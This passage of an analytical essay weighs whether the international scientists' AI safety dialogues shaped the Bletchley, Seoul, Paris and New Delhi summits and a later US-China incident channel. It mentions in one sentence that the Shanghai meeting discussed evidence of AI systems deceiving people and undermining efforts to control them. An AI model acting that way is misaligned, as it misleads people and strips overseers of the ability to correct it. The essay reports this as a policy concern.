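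The proposals from Venice were more detailed and in some ways more realistic. The scientists wanted an international body to ensure that countries adopted minimum measures, including the registration of models. Developers would submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Systems that approached a red line would face stricter checks. The scientists kept the one-third target in a softer form, as the eventual size of independent global research funds. Policymakers joined them on the second day, and the signatories included an official from Singapore's digital regulator.

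In Shanghai, the scientists focused on evidence that AI systems were already deceiving people and undermining attempts to control them. They met officials again and asked for red lines that countries could verify. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also discussed safety privately with Chinese officials. Concordia's founder signed the Shanghai statement, so the newsletter is not an independent source on the dialogue's importance.

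### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The dialogues most plausibly influenced the Seoul summit. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Such thresholds are a kind of red line. One of the companies was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement in March. Asking Zhipu why it joined would probably be the best first step in investigating whether the dialogues had any influence.

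The rival explanation is again strong. The companies set their own thresholds, whereas the scientists wanted common limits enforced by governments. Anthropic had published a policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023, before the first dialogue, and the scientists acknowledged in Venice that they were building on voluntary commitments of this kind. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that in Seoul governments also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, neither of which was the dialogues' concern.

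The Paris summit turned away from safety. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers had practically removed discussion of risk. Groups that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to hire hotel rooms, and Bengio's report, the summit series' main scientific product, was given a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the Bletchley process and was disappointed, so he may have put the contrast strongly, but the summit's declaration, which Britain and the United States refused to sign, supports his account. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, it was about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and cooperation, and its few concrete actions included a public-interest AI platform and a network of observatories to study employment.

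The Venice dialogue had put forward its plan five months before the summit. In the week before the summit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to lead, held a large conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris and issued a ten-point call to action, as CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025) describes. The conference was not residential, but it had eminent speakers, good timing and a convenient location. The governments still chose a different approach from those proposed at the two meetings.

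At New Delhi in February 2026, supporters of safety coordination again met on the sidelines of the official programme. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a session there where Russell spoke. The organisers, AI Safety Connect, who hold such meetings at AI summits and at the UN General Assembly, were still warning that companies were deploying AI faster than safety measures could keep up. No summit from Bletchley to New Delhi has adopted compulsory registration, mandatory shutdown or the one-third target.

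### Did any host hold a meeting to prepare a summit?

There seems to be no public evidence that Wilton Park held a meeting specifically to prepare for an AI summit, though one of its closed events could have done so. The report on the October 2023 consultation at St George's House does not show that the consultation's recommendations entered the Bletchley negotiations. Ditchley's part in the dialogue is the closest example of such preparation, and there the scientists were the ones trying to inform governments.

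The British government documented 24 events before the Bletchley summit at which it collected ideas, and ministers attended most of them. According to the chair's summary, such conversations helped make the summit's discussions practical. The government's account of the events does not mention the scientists' dialogue. Officials may have left private contacts out of a public document, but anyone who claims that Ditchley shaped Bletchley has to explain why the events with an official role were not enough to shape it.

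It is also hard to trace policy directly to those meetings. The government included some views in its summary because a single participant had offered a "valuable insight", and it did not check whether anyone else agreed. Even an event that ministers attended may have had little effect on the final agenda.

### The case for influence

The dialogues' defenders can argue that trust matters more than the adoption of any one demand. Chinese and American institutions lead in AI and have few easy ways to discuss its dangers together. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of each statement, and seven people signed all four: the conveners, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. Their continued participation is decent evidence of a working relationship, which would be difficult to build at a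 two-day summit.

Through the Beijing Academy of AI, these relationships can influence Chinese policy. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the academy as closely involved in the dialogues and judges that its work on international cooperation is probably its greatest contribution to AI safety. The government backs the academy, so its leaders can take an idea to officials more easily than a Western professor can.

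It is harder to establish how much of this began at Ditchley Park. The four conveners published a joint paper four days after the meeting, so they must have been working on it beforehand. Russell had his own links to the Beijing academy and has spoken at its safety forums. The dialogue probably strengthened an existing network and brought more people into it. That would be a real achievement, though a smaller one than creating the contact between the two groups.

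Shared wording slightly strengthens the case. The scientists used "red lines" and capability thresholds before governments discussed thresholds at Seoul, and they linked national safety rules to an international body early on. But none of these phrases is unusual enough to identify its source, and governments ignored the most distinctive proposals, such as the one-third target.

The overlap in people is stronger evidence, especially where the same person attended both the dialogue and the summit. Bengio could take an argument from Ditchley Park to Bletchley and then use it in writing the scientific report, though he would have had much of the same access without the dialogue. The evidence doesn't include testimony from an official who remembers hearing an argument from the dialogue and acting on it.

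### The case against

The dates rule out the strongest claim about Bletchley, that the scientists set its agenda. Weaker claims persist mainly because nobody has tested them. No negotiator appears to have credited the dialogue with any line of the declaration, and no published drafts show whether the text changed between 20 October and 1 November.

AI summits do not pass laws, so they were never likely to make registration compulsory, and their failure to do so is weaker evidence against the dialogue's influence than it may seem. A fairer test is whether governments promised to work towards compulsory registration, and they made no such promise.

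The Paris summit is harder for the dialogues' supporters to explain. By then the group had met three times, grown more prominent and published a much fuller plan, yet the summit moved further from the group's position. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and others underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks earlier and France wanted investment, and trust among the scientists could do little about either.

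The dialogues may still have had an effect. The Paris summit might have given safety even less attention without them, and a later setback cannot undo any influence they had on Bletchley or Seoul. But this kind of argument could be used to excuse any result. Supporters who credit the dialogues when a summit takes up safety should be willing to lower their estimate of the dialogues' influence when a summit drops it.

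Analysts disagreed about what to do next. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* discusses splitting later summits into one track on frontier safety and another on AI for the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to try to bring Bletchley's goals back into the Indian summit, and preferred separate channels for security. He later signed the Shanghai statement, which suggests he saw the scientists' dialogues as one of those channels.

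### Washington, Beijing and Geneva

The most important official step towards what the scientists wanted happened outside the summit series. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in September 2026, American and Chinese negotiators explored a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced an official dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. In 2023, the scientists had asked governments to track incidents, and in 2024 they had asked them to plan for emergencies together.

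This is a better match than most of what the summits produced, and it involves the two countries the dialogues were designed to bring together. But hotlines date from the Cold War, and both governments had new reasons to fear an accident or a cyberattack. Neither agreed to slow down, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), and Trump said before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". No official has publicly attributed the channel to the scientists.

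The scientists' network was still active earlier that year, though less visibly. IDAIS had planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026, but there is no public sign that it took place. In March the Safe AI Forum visited Tsinghua for a meeting that experts from China's AI safety association also attended, according to the university's institute for AI governance (I-AIIG, 2026). Four days later the Forum helped run a workshop in Shanghai for nearly 20 experts. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) says they discussed how countries could verify an AI agreement and which diplomatic meetings in 2026 might create an opportunity for one.

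Private meetings also have more competition than they did in 2023. Before a session of the UN's dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026, organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, while governments' top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI.

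Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. None of the three British hosts appears to have announced a meeting to prepare for it. If one does, it could make its influence much easier to check than Ditchley's was in 2023. It could meet before Swiss officials settle the agenda, publish its proposals immediately, and later ask those officials which proposals were new to them.
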